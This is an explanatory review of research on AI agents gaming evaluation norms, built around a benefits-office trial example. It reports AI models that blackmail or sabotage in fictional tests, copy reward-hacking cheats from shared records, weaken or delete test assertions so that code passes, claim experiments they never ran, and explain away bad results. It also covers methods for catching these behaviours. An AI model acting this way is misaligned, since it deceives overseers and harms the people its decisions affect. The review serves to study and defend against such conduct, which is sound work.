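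*Rubric Armor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a way to find missing criteria before training begins. One model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric that required only the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 74% for the best competing method. In the benefits office, the attacking model might propose fifty easy claims, and the developer would then add a criterion about power. But the method can fix a weakness only if the attacking model finds it and the checking model flags it as a fault.

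### Does it help to teach the reason for the norm?

A developer could also try to teach the agent what trials are for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a different problem. They put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime, and it took such an action in 22% of tests.

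The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. The good behaviour was the same in both sets, so the explanations probably caused most of the further drop.

The researchers got equally good results from a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The model trained on these also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the original tests. The quality of the explanations also mattered, since the rate of bad behaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution more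 closely.

For the trial norm, the equivalent would be examples in which the agent explains to a manager why fifty easy claims can't settle the question, or why a change is so easy to reverse that a trial would only waste time. An agent that learned from these might recognise a worthless trial in situations its training didn't cover. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Teaching an agent why trials matter may also not be enough. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it. They found that the benefits of teaching Claude about its constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, but they had chosen training tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which was consistent with what Claude had been taught. A developer who teaches an agent why trials matter and then rewards it for token trials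 is rewarding behaviour that conflicts with the lesson.

Good behaviour may not carry over to new situations either. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the tests, and the model's rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An agent might similarly propose sound trials in cases like its training examples, but a token trial when it faces an unfamiliar backlog of claims.

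Rewarding an agent for the reasons it states would be risky, because the agent could learn to add a convincing explanation as just another part of the proposal. Written reasons may also reveal less as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and warns that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems.

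### Agents can copy a shortcut from each other

An agent can pick up a shortcut while it is working, as well as in training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the answer the test expected, and its instructions expressly forbade cheating. Agents could also see a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

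Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights did not change during the experiments, so the difference came entirely from what the agents had read. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

Agents seem to have treated approval partly as permission. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label, they copied it far more often if it was marked as accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone with no examples but were told in one sentence that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. In teams that had an empty record and did not see the sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated. But the record also showed agents how to cheat, which may explain why many copied even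 rejected work.

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them involved programming. Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

An office could plausibly create the same problem by keeping an archive of approved trial proposals for its agents to consult. If a manager once approved a trial of fifty easy claims, other agents might treat it as a model of an acceptable trial. They might copy it even more readily than the agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats, because no instruction forbids a small and uninformative trial.

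Correcting the record helps, but it works better when done early. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents copying it fell from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. The office would therefore do better to check whether a trial could inform the decision before adding the proposal to the archive.

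## How can a token trial be told from a cheap honest one?

A trial of fifty claims over two days might be a token or a sensible precaution, depending on what the benefits office needs to find out. The trial norm asks for small, cheap trials, so an evaluator can't treat smallness or cheapness as a sign of gaming. A trial can be empty, with no realistic result that would change the decision, in at least five ways:

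- The trial has too few cases, so chance variation hides the harm.
- It ends before the harm can appear. Suppose half of all wrong decisions come to light through complaints within six weeks, and half of the remainder in the six weeks after that. After two days, the office would have heard about only 3% of them.
- It runs where nothing can go wrong, such as on claims from people with one employer and a steady wage.
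- It measures something that cannot fail. If the agent reports the share of claims for which the software produced a decision, the figure could be 100% even if every decision was wrong.
- It has no decision rule, so the manager can take any result as encouragement.

Only the first of these mistakes is about the number of cases, so an agent could make the other four even with 20,000 claims. A short trial can also be honest if somebody looks for the harm, as the caseworkers do in the good proposal, instead of waiting for complaints.

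### How many claims does the office need?

The answer depends on the smallest rise in errors that would matter to the office. Suppose the old process gets 5% of claims wrong, and the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7% (a power of 80%) with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual formula for the number of claims in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

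where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new error rates, 1.96 reflects the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 reflects the power. This gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 claims in each group.

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Claims needed in each group (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8,150 |
| 7% | 2,200 |
| 8% | 1,050 |
| 10% | 430 |
| 15% | 140 |

With 2,000 claims in each group, the good proposal has about a 76% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. With fifty in each group, that chance drops to about 7%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm.

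Serious errors need a different calculation, because the agent may report that it found none. Suppose a serious error means stopping somebody's payments altogether. If this happens in 2% of claims, fifty random claims will contain no such error 36% of the time. Even at a rate of 5.8%, they will contain none 5% of the time. Finding no serious errors in a trial of fifty claims therefore doesn't rule out a rate of nearly 6%, which at full scale would be over 11,000 claims a year.

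Statisticians estimate the highest error rate still reasonably possible after a clean trial by dividing three by the number of cases, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 2,000 clean claims, the limit is 0.15%, or 300 claims a year. This limit applies only to the kinds of claim in the sample.

### Coding agents already write tests that cannot fail

A software test is a small trial that runs part of a program and checks the outcome with *assertions*, lines that make the test fail if the outcome is wrong. A test with no assertions still runs the code, but it usually fails only if the program crashes. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) studied 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files in public projects, and concluded that counting test files substantially overstates how much the agents verified.

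A test's assertions don't help if they hold whatever the program does. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checks for this problem by breaking a program and running the agent's tests on the broken version. In one task, the benchmark replaced a function that processes email with a single line that returned zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test using messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct behaviour was to do nothing, so the test's three assertions also held for the broken function. A better test would have told the function to delete messages and then checked that the mailbox had shrunk from three messages to one.

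An evaluator could test a proposed trial the same way, by deliberately using tax records that are two years out of date. If the planned measure barely changes, the trial can't detect the problem the office is worried about.

Agents also tend to test simple functions and avoid complicated logic, even when told to test as much of a program as possible. *SCATE* (2026) describes this as "lazy generation" and gives an example in which Google's Gemini CLI reported that its tests were "generated and verified" when they covered only 31% of the code's branches (the alternative paths a program can take).

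Feedback from running tests can make the problem worse. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek, writing tests on its own, with three coding agents that used the same model but could run and repair their tests. The agents often removed a failure by weakening or deleting a strict check. Faulty or missing checks of this kind appeared in 67% of the agents' faulty sets of tests in Java and 82% in Python. DeepSeek alone more often made mistakes when simulating the other parts of the program. The comparison covers one model and one run, but it is plausible that feedback has this effect, because an agent can make a test pass by making it less demanding.

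People write weak tests too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents' tests contained an explicit check more often than human developers' tests in all three settings it compared. Its data were inconclusive on whether agents weaken existing tests more often than developers do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found a smaller gap in quality than expected, with agents using somewhat more weak assertions than people but not doing dramatically worse. Explicit checks don't rule out an empty test, since GPT-5.4's useless test contained three. But these comparisons suggest that an evaluator should hold human and agent proposals to the same standard.

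### Experiments that agents reported but did not run

Scientific research is closer to the benefits office's problem, because the agent has to choose an experiment that would answer a question. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents 15 published or forthcoming scientific papers and asked for a follow-up to each. A scientist behind each original paper chose the direction of the follow-up and set conditions for it. One set of conditions concerned integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the records of the experiments.

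Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Many had several of these faults.

A submission failed if it broke a single condition, but 104 submissions would still have failed if the pass mark had been 90% of the conditions. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead is less certain than the general pattern.

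Lee and colleagues then read the working records behind 64 submissions. In 58, the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 21, it had cut the required work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

An agent can mislead itself. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that the work was complete, but based it on the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs. A trial can go wrong in the same way if the agent measures success against what it decided to do instead of what the manager needed to know.

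When Lee and colleagues compared different papers by the same agent, they found no meaningful link between the time it spent and the share of conditions it met. Some of the failures probably reflect the difficulty of the research, and the benchmark does not show that the agents meant to deceive anybody. But an evaluator who relied on the agents' summaries would often have credited them with experiments that did not exist.

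### Drug trials run for marketing

Drug companies have sometimes run trials for reasons that have little to do with the results. Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, define a *seeding trial* as a study that seems to answer a scientific question but mainly serves marketing. Their example is ADVANTAGE, in which Merck compared the stomach side effects of its new painkiller, Vioxx, with those of an older drug, naproxen. According to NEJM Clinician, 600 investigators began giving 2,785 patients Vioxx and 2,772 naproxen about two months before US regulators approved Vioxx. One goal listed in an internal presentation was to give the investigators experience with Vioxx around its launch. Merck later tracked how many Vioxx prescriptions the investigators wrote.

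ADVANTAGE had over 5,500 patients and a randomized comparison, so it would pass most tests of a trial's size and design. In *Bad seed?* (2008), Hill says that the science behind it was sound, and that the most important question was whether experts still disagreed about the answer. Hill thinks they did not, because Merck had already studied the drug's effects on the stomach and was running a better trial at the same time. So a trial can also be a token one because somebody already knows the answer.

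Merck denies that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial. Jonathan Edelman of Merck's research laboratories argued that no trial in ordinary doctors' practices had yet compared Vioxx with the most commonly used alternative. Hill and colleagues had worked as paid consultants for people suing Merck, and they acknowledge that documents from one company may not show what others do. The documents are good evidence that the marketing division wanted the trial, but weaker evidence that doctors had nothing to learn from it.

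STEPS, a trial of the epilepsy drug Neurontin, was weaker scientifically. Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study* reports that Parke-Davis recruited 772 investigators and 2,759 patients, fewer than four patients per investigator. The trial had no comparison group, and everybody knew which drug the patients were taking. Before releasing any clinical results, Parke-Davis analysed how the trial had affected the investigators' prescribing. In its marketing plans, the company described the trial itself, not the expected findings, as a key way to promote the drug. An agent rewarded for proposing a trial has a similar reason not to care about the findings.

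Barbour, Burch and colleagues (2016), in *Characterisation of trials where marketing purposes have been influential in study design*, looked for such trials without seeing the companies' documents. They examined 194 drug trials that leading medical journals published in 2011. Six of the researchers rated each trial, and together they suspected 41 of serving marketing purposes. The suspected trials recruited at a median of 171 centres, compared with 13 for the rest. This difference is partly due to the method, because the raters had agreed in advance to treat many centres with few patients each as a warning sign.

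Other features did not help much. In suspected trials, doctors were less likely to know which treatment a patient was receiving, and side effects were often reported better. When an algorithm sorted the trials into two groups by their reported features, one group contained 36 of the 41 suspected trials but also 33 that the raters had cleared. The journals' editors disagreed that marketing had played a key part in any of the trials. Nobody had the internal documents needed to settle this, so the study can't show how often the raters were right. It suggests that a checklist of visible features would wrongly flag many honest trials.

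A large sample doesn't prove that a trial is honest either. *Clinical drug trials in general practice*, a Norwegian review, discusses a suspected seeding trial of the stomach drug esomeprazole that had higher statistical power than usual. The larger sample gave the company a reason to involve about 400 family doctors, each of whom enrolled only a handful of patients.

### How judges assessed Japan's whaling programme

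The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) offers a more useful test. A treaty bans commercial whaling but lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan issued permits for a programme that aimed to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia argued that the programme was not really for research. The judges ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits did not qualify for the exemption.

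The judges asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable for its stated aims. They did not base their decision on what Japanese officials privately wanted, or ask whether the programme was the best possible way to do the research. They accepted that it involved activities that could broadly count as scientific research, but found that the evidence did not justify killing whales on the scale Japan had planned. Evaluators could use a similar test for agents, because they can examine a trial's design more reliably than an agent's motives.

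Some of the samples were too small. Japan's plan stated that detecting one of the changes Japan considered important would require at least 131 fin whales a year, but it set a target of 50. An expert witness for Japan also testified that the programme could not sample fin whales at random, because most of them lived outside the research area and the ships could take only the smaller ones.

The judges also doubted that the minke sample needed to be so large. A table in the full text of the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* shows that detecting a particular fall in the pregnancy rate would require 663 minke whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. Japan used six years for minke whales and twelve for the other two species, without a consistent explanation. Its choices for different research questions repeatedly led to a total of about 850. The judges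 thought this supported Australia's argument that Japan had started with the total and chosen the assumptions to fit.

An agent could also justify a token trial by planning to detect only a large rise in errors. For example, fifty claims in each group give 80% power to detect a rise from 5% to 24%. The calculation would be correct, but the trial could miss a rise to 20%, which no manager would regard as harmless. An evaluator should therefore check the agent's reason for choosing that rise as well as its arithmetic.

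The factors that the judges considered translate into questions about the benefits office's trial:

| What the judges considered | What an evaluator could ask |
|---|---|
| Whether the research needed to kill whales | Could the office learn this without changing anybody's payments? |
| The number of whales | Why does the trial need this many claims, and not half or twice as many? |
| How Japan chose the sample sizes | What rise in errors could the trial detect, and why does that rise matter? |
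| Planned and actual catches | Did the trial include the claims it was meant to include? If not, did the agent revise the plan? |
| The time frame | When does the trial end, and could the harm appear by then? |
| The scientific results | What did the office learn that bears on its decision? |
| Co-operation with other researchers | Has somebody already answered the question? |

Some of these questions can be answered only after the trial. By the time of the judgment, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from a total of nine whales and did not address the programme's aims. Japan had also caught far fewer whales than planned in most seasons, and no humpbacks, yet it had not changed its aims or targets.

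An agent could exploit a gap in this test, because the judges declined to assess whether Japan's scientific aims were important. If an agent says it aims to confirm that the software can find a tax record, fifty easy claims are a reasonable way to do that. The evaluator must therefore also ask which decision a bad result would change. The judges also had expert witnesses and a determined opponent to challenge Japan's account, while a judge model may have only the agent's proposal.

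### Would this punish small trials?

If evaluators reject trials for being too small, agents may propose bigger ones. Any mistake would then harm more claimants, and the office might lose useful quick checks. The whaling and esomeprazole cases show that a demand for more data can become an excuse. An evaluator should therefore reward a trial for how much it helps the decision, weighed against its drawbacks, rather than for its size.

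Suppose a successful change leaves the error rate at 5%, a failed one raises it to 7%, and the office adopts the change if the trial shows a rise of less than 1.5 percentage points. The office's stakes and starting odds are the same as before.

| Claims in each group | Chance that a harmless change passes | Chance that a harmful change passes | Extra wrong decisions in the trial if the change is harmful | Value before costs (units) |
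|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 42% | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | 86% | 37% | 10 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 98% | 24% | 40 | 22 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 9% | 160 | 27 |

The smallest trial protects only the people in it. If the manager goes ahead with a harmful change, it will cause 4,000 extra wrong decisions a year. The 2,000-claim trial would usually prevent this, though it would cause about 40 wrong decisions, which the office has promised to correct. Quadrupling the sample adds only about 6 units of value and causes another 120 wrong decisions, so the largest trial may well not be worth the extra errors.

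Fifty claims can be enough for a different question. Suppose the only danger is that the software will match claimants to other people's tax records, and the office expects this to happen either in one claim in ten or in one in a thousand. It draws fifty claims at random and stops if it finds any mismatch. If the rate is one in ten, the trial will miss the problem only 0.5% of the time. This trial is worth about 26 units, nearly as much as the trial with 8,000 claims in each group, and a caseworker could probably check the claims in a day or two.

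The office can sometimes get a better answer without a bigger trial. The judges criticised Japan for failing to study whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of other methods. The office could similarly decide each claim under both the old and new processes, but pay only what the old one decides. This removes the chance differences between two groups of claimants. If the new process introduces an error in 3% of claims and corrects an error in 1%, about 780 claims give the same 80% power as 4,400 split across two groups. Nobody receives a wrong payment because of the new process. However, this kind of trial can't show whether claimants would report changes in their income less carefully once their payslips no longer mattered. If the office's decision depends on that, it still needs a live trial.

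## What if the trial is run and its result changes nothing?

A trial can be large, random and carefully measured, and still be useless because nobody acts on a bad result. Suppose the benefits office finds that 7.5% of decisions are wrong under the new process, compared with 5% under the old one. Under the decision rule, the office should keep the old process. The agent might recommend the full change anyway, without mentioning the errors. It might mention them but blame an unusual month. Or it might report the failure plainly, and the manager might go ahead because the minister has already announced the change. Retraining could help if the agent ignores the result or explains it away, but not if the manager overrules an honest report.

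The office loses the same amount in each case. If a failed result stops the change only half the time, at random, the 80% trial described earlier is worth 5 units instead of 10. An eight-week trial also delays the change, so it is better than going ahead immediately only if a failure would stop the change more than a third of the time.

### Do agents neglect evidence when nothing rewards it?

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did and wrote) as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on. In 68% of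 these traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief. Only 26% included a belief revised because evidence had refuted it.

These percentages count traces, so an agent that used nine results and ignored one could still be among the 68%. A trace in which nothing was refuted couldn't contain a revision, so the 26% isn't the share of refuted beliefs that agents gave up. Neglect was more common in tasks that mainly involved following a procedure (82%) than in those that involved testing hypotheses (60%), and an unused result may do less harm in a routine procedure. The labels seem reliable, since human experts agreed with 95.7% of them in a check of 25 traces.

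Developers have released newer models since then, so the exact rates may be out of date. Changing the software around the model probably wouldn't help much, because that software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in task success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond, they usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the problem came back in another form. A sample of failures leaves out the runs that agents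 rescued, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, found an explanation that doesn't involve gaming. They tested seven models on simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. Each model could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects. It then had to name the fault before repairing the organism. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but identified the fault in only 55% of them.

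When agents failed to name the right fault, lack of evidence was rarely the reason. Where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues showed the models records of finished investigations and asked them to choose between two possible faults. The models were right 88–100% of the time when the records included each fault's predicted result for every experiment, and 51–74% of the time when they didn't. The models could recognise a decisive result but often couldn't work out what each fault predicted. A trial proposal should therefore state in advance what the office would expect to see if the change is harmless and what it would expect if the change is harmful.

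The models also read too much into weak results. When both faults predicted almost the same reading, the models recognised only 30–53% of the time that the result was uninformative, and usually chose whichever prediction was numerically closer. An agent might similarly treat a chance difference between two groups of fifty claims as support for the change.

An evaluator can look for gaming by testing the agent before and after the training that rewards trial proposals. If the agent ignored failed trials before that training, the training didn't create the problem, though it may not have fixed it either. If the agent ignores failed trials more often as the reward rises, reward hacking is more likely. The evaluator can also give the agent the predictions for each outcome. If the agent then follows the result, it probably ignored earlier results because it lacked skill rather than because it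 was gaming the rule.

### What do agents do when the evidence is reversed?

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested directly whether agents' answers depend on the data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from a biology benchmark, each of which an agent could answer by analysing a file of gene activity in individual cells. They made three altered versions of each file:

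- **Intact:** the cells and genes appear in a different order and some labels change, but the data support the same answer.
- **Withdrawn:** the evidence for the correct answer is missing, so the data no longer settle the question.
- **Reversed:** the data support a different answer.

They chose a statistic for each question in advance and recalculated it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They then ran the same agent with the same instructions on each version, in a fresh workspace every time.

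One benchmark question was which of four genes identifies a tendon's endothelial cells, which line its blood vessels. The correct answer was PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the file, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When they swapped its values with those of another gene, PAX7, Opus 5.5 still chose PECAM1. It received full marks both times.

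Zhang and Li's measure, *evidence-grounded accuracy*, counts a correct answer only if the agent also changes its answer or reports that evidence is missing when the evidence is withdrawn, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
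| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% for ordinary accuracy but only 41% for evidence-grounded accuracy. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because the models gave the same answer 98% of the time when the evidence was intact. Haiku had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. On a stricter version of evidence-grounded accuracy, which requires the agent to say that evidence is missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

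A scientist might reasonably distrust a file that contradicts established biology, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, the Claude models followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, while their accuracy on the original data barely changed. The models could analyse the data, so what they already knew about the genes had probably been overriding it.

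Gogleva and colleagues used invented genes, so the models had no remembered facts to rely on, and in that experiment they had difficulty reasoning from the results. Agents can therefore neglect evidence because they have a strong prior belief or because they can't work out what the evidence means. Neither experiment rewarded the models for neglecting evidence, although their earlier training may have.

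The benefits office could adapt the test with codes by calling the two processes A and B. If the agent recommends stopping when it doesn't know which process it proposed, but recommends going ahead when it knows, it can interpret the result but is favouring its own proposal.

### Why can't a single run show whether the result mattered?

Zhang and Li also prove that no score computed from one run can establish whether the answer depended on the data. For any run, another agent could take the same steps and give the same answer on the same data, but behave differently on other data. If the evidence were reversed, one agent would follow it and change its answer, while the other would repeat its original answer. A score that uses only the original run and the answer key must give both agents the same mark, because its inputs are identical.

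In the benefits office, one agent might recommend the change because the trial passed, while another would recommend it whatever the result. When the trial passes, both can write the same carefully explained report, so even a more capable judge can't tell the agents apart by reading it more closely.

The proof doesn't show that agents of the second kind are common. An evaluator who has seen an agent handle many trials has more evidence than a single run provides. An agent that recommends the change after a failed trial has already broken the decision rule, so the difficulty mainly concerns passed trials. The proof also covers only scores computed from the run. If a short program applied the decision rule, an evaluator could read the program and see how it would treat a failure.

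### Showing the benefits agent a failed trial

Suppose the real trial passes, with 110 wrong decisions out of 2,000 under the new process and 100 out of 2,000 under the old one, and saves eight days per claim. An evaluator could restore the agent to its state just before the results arrived and give it altered copies:

| Version | Wrong decisions, old process | Wrong decisions, new process | Right recommendation |
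|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 110 | Adopt the change |
| Intact, with claims reordered and renumbered | 100 | 110 | Adopt the change |
| Reversed | 100 | 150 | Keep the old process |
| Withdrawn | 100 | Missing | Report that the trial doesn't settle the question |

This affects no claimants if the agent works in an isolated copy of the office's systems and its recommendation doesn't reach the manager. It mainly takes the evaluator's time. Zhang and Li built and checked every altered file by hand, which is one reason they covered so few questions. The evaluator also needs repeated runs, because an agent may respond differently each time. If it correctly rejects the change in all ten reversed runs, it could still be ignoring as many as 26% of failed trials. Sixty correct runs would lower that limit to about 5%. Zhang and Li's Claude runs typically took less than a minute, but an agent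 reading the records of 4,000 claims would probably need longer.

The agent may notice the edit. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a swap by means of a file name stored inside a compressed file. In the office, the agent might find a caseworker's email praising the results, or a total that no longer matches the individual claims. An agent that suspects it is being tested might follow the evidence only for that reason, and the evaluator would then overestimate how well it behaves in ordinary work. The evaluator should change every summary and related record, and pass the original through the same software so that all the files look alike.

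An agent might also decide that the altered data are wrong. When Zhang and Li moved the activity of a gene called RHO from one type of light-sensitive eye cell to another, Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. Questioning a surprising figure can be good practice, so the evaluator should check whether the agent is equally suspicious of good news. Another copy could show only 20 wrong decisions under the new process. An agent that accepts this figure but disputes the 150 applies a double standard.

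The form of the question matters too. Zhang and Li added "the provided data are insufficient" as an answer option. The Claude models never chose it on the original data, but once the evidence was gone, the share of available credit they earned for keeping the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped much less when the evidence was reversed, because the data then supported a definite answer. The office's report template should include the same option.

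A judge model can undo this work if it is given the wrong answer key. Zhang and Li had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the runs while holding the original answers. When it compared a run that followed the reversed evidence with one that didn't, it rated the first higher only about 12% of the time. The figure rose to 82% when they told it that matching the answer key was not enough and the agent's own analysis had to support the answer. The office's judge should therefore work from the trial result and the decision rule, not from the outcome the manager hopes for.

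### How an agent can explain a bad result away

Reinterpretation is harder to catch than neglect because the report may contain all the right numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent analysed the same data 20 times. With neutral instructions, Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7) concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs. When the researchers told it to explore defensible methods and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reported support in 18.

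The estimates hardly changed. The average share that were statistically significant in the hypothesis's direction rose from 19% to 26%, with overlapping margins of error. But the agent drew a different conclusion from the estimates. Codex (using GPT-5.5) received the same instruction, and its count rose only from 3 runs to 5.

Alizadeh and colleagues had asked the agents for favourable results, so this is better evidence of obedience than of reward hacking. When they only told the agents to act as a researcher who believed the hypothesis, the verdicts changed much less, from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. A manager who mentions a preference may therefore do less damage than one who asks for the strongest case for the change.

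Agents can also select a method by its result. In one set of analyses in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents chose a particular method at least twice as often, and up to 12.6 times as often, when it gave the most significant result. The researchers detected this by replaying the analysis, and found that it varied with the model and the context. In the benefits office, an agent could look at the errors before deciding whether to count underpayments of less than a pound.

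An agent that passes one test of honesty can still ignore a trial's result. *Position* (2026) describes a physics agent that correctly rejected a false belief the researchers had planted, then defended its own choice of measure with three claims that its tables contradicted. An agent may even admit the failure and carry on. One of Lee and colleagues' research agents acknowledged missing its target and wrote the paper around the result.

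### Does it help to fix the decision rule first?

A decision rule leaves less room for this, but it matters who writes and applies it. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict. When it was told to favour the hypothesis, only 8 of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule then reported support for the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent mostly avoided rules instead of loosening them.

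A rule that the agent writes and applies on its own seems to offer little protection. Of the 20 runs, 18 reported support, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so. The agent wrote those rules after receiving the biased instruction, and only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan.

The manager should therefore approve the rule before the trial and store it where the agent can't edit it. A short program can then apply the rule to the results. The agent may still argue for an exception, but the manager would see the program's output first. The rule also needs to state what counts as a wrong decision, the date when counting stops and how to treat claims with missing payslips. Otherwise the agent could settle these points after seeing the results.

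The benefits office can approve its rule before any of the trial claims exist, a protection that not every analysis has. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that registering a plan in advance is weak protection when a language model does the measuring, because a researcher can run an analysis and revise it as soon as they see the result. If a language model later judged which of the trial's decisions were wrong, an agent could keep rewording the instructions until the model counted fewer errors. The office should either commit to a model and its instructions in advance or leave the checking to caseworkers, as in the original proposal.

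In *Trying It Out*, a review of policy pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) doubts that setting success criteria in advance works in practice, because officials would add so many caveats that the criteria would become "void for vagueness". Jowell instead suggests publishing a timetable for releasing the results, so that nobody can quietly suppress them. The objection to preset criteria is stronger for a national policy with many aims than for an office with two measures. Even in such an office, a rule can miss something important, such as a few errors that leave families with no money. The manager should be able to overrule it, but should record the reason.

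### Does it help to log every change of belief?

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a more detailed record, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent logs each hypothesis with the probability that it is true. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence and giving a reason, and it can't delete or overwrite earlier entries. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less.

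The test of the protocol used GPT-5.5 on questions about crystal structures. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, a new piece of evidence led directly to an updated belief 78% of the time. The comparison used only three runs of each kind, and the planning agent had no log for recording beliefs, so it may have updated some without the change being recorded.

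The log also depends on the agent's honesty, because the agent chooses the probabilities and certifies that its own evidence is sound. No hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 was refuted. The agent may have judged those hypotheses well, or it may have tested them too gently. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent ran calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent auditor.

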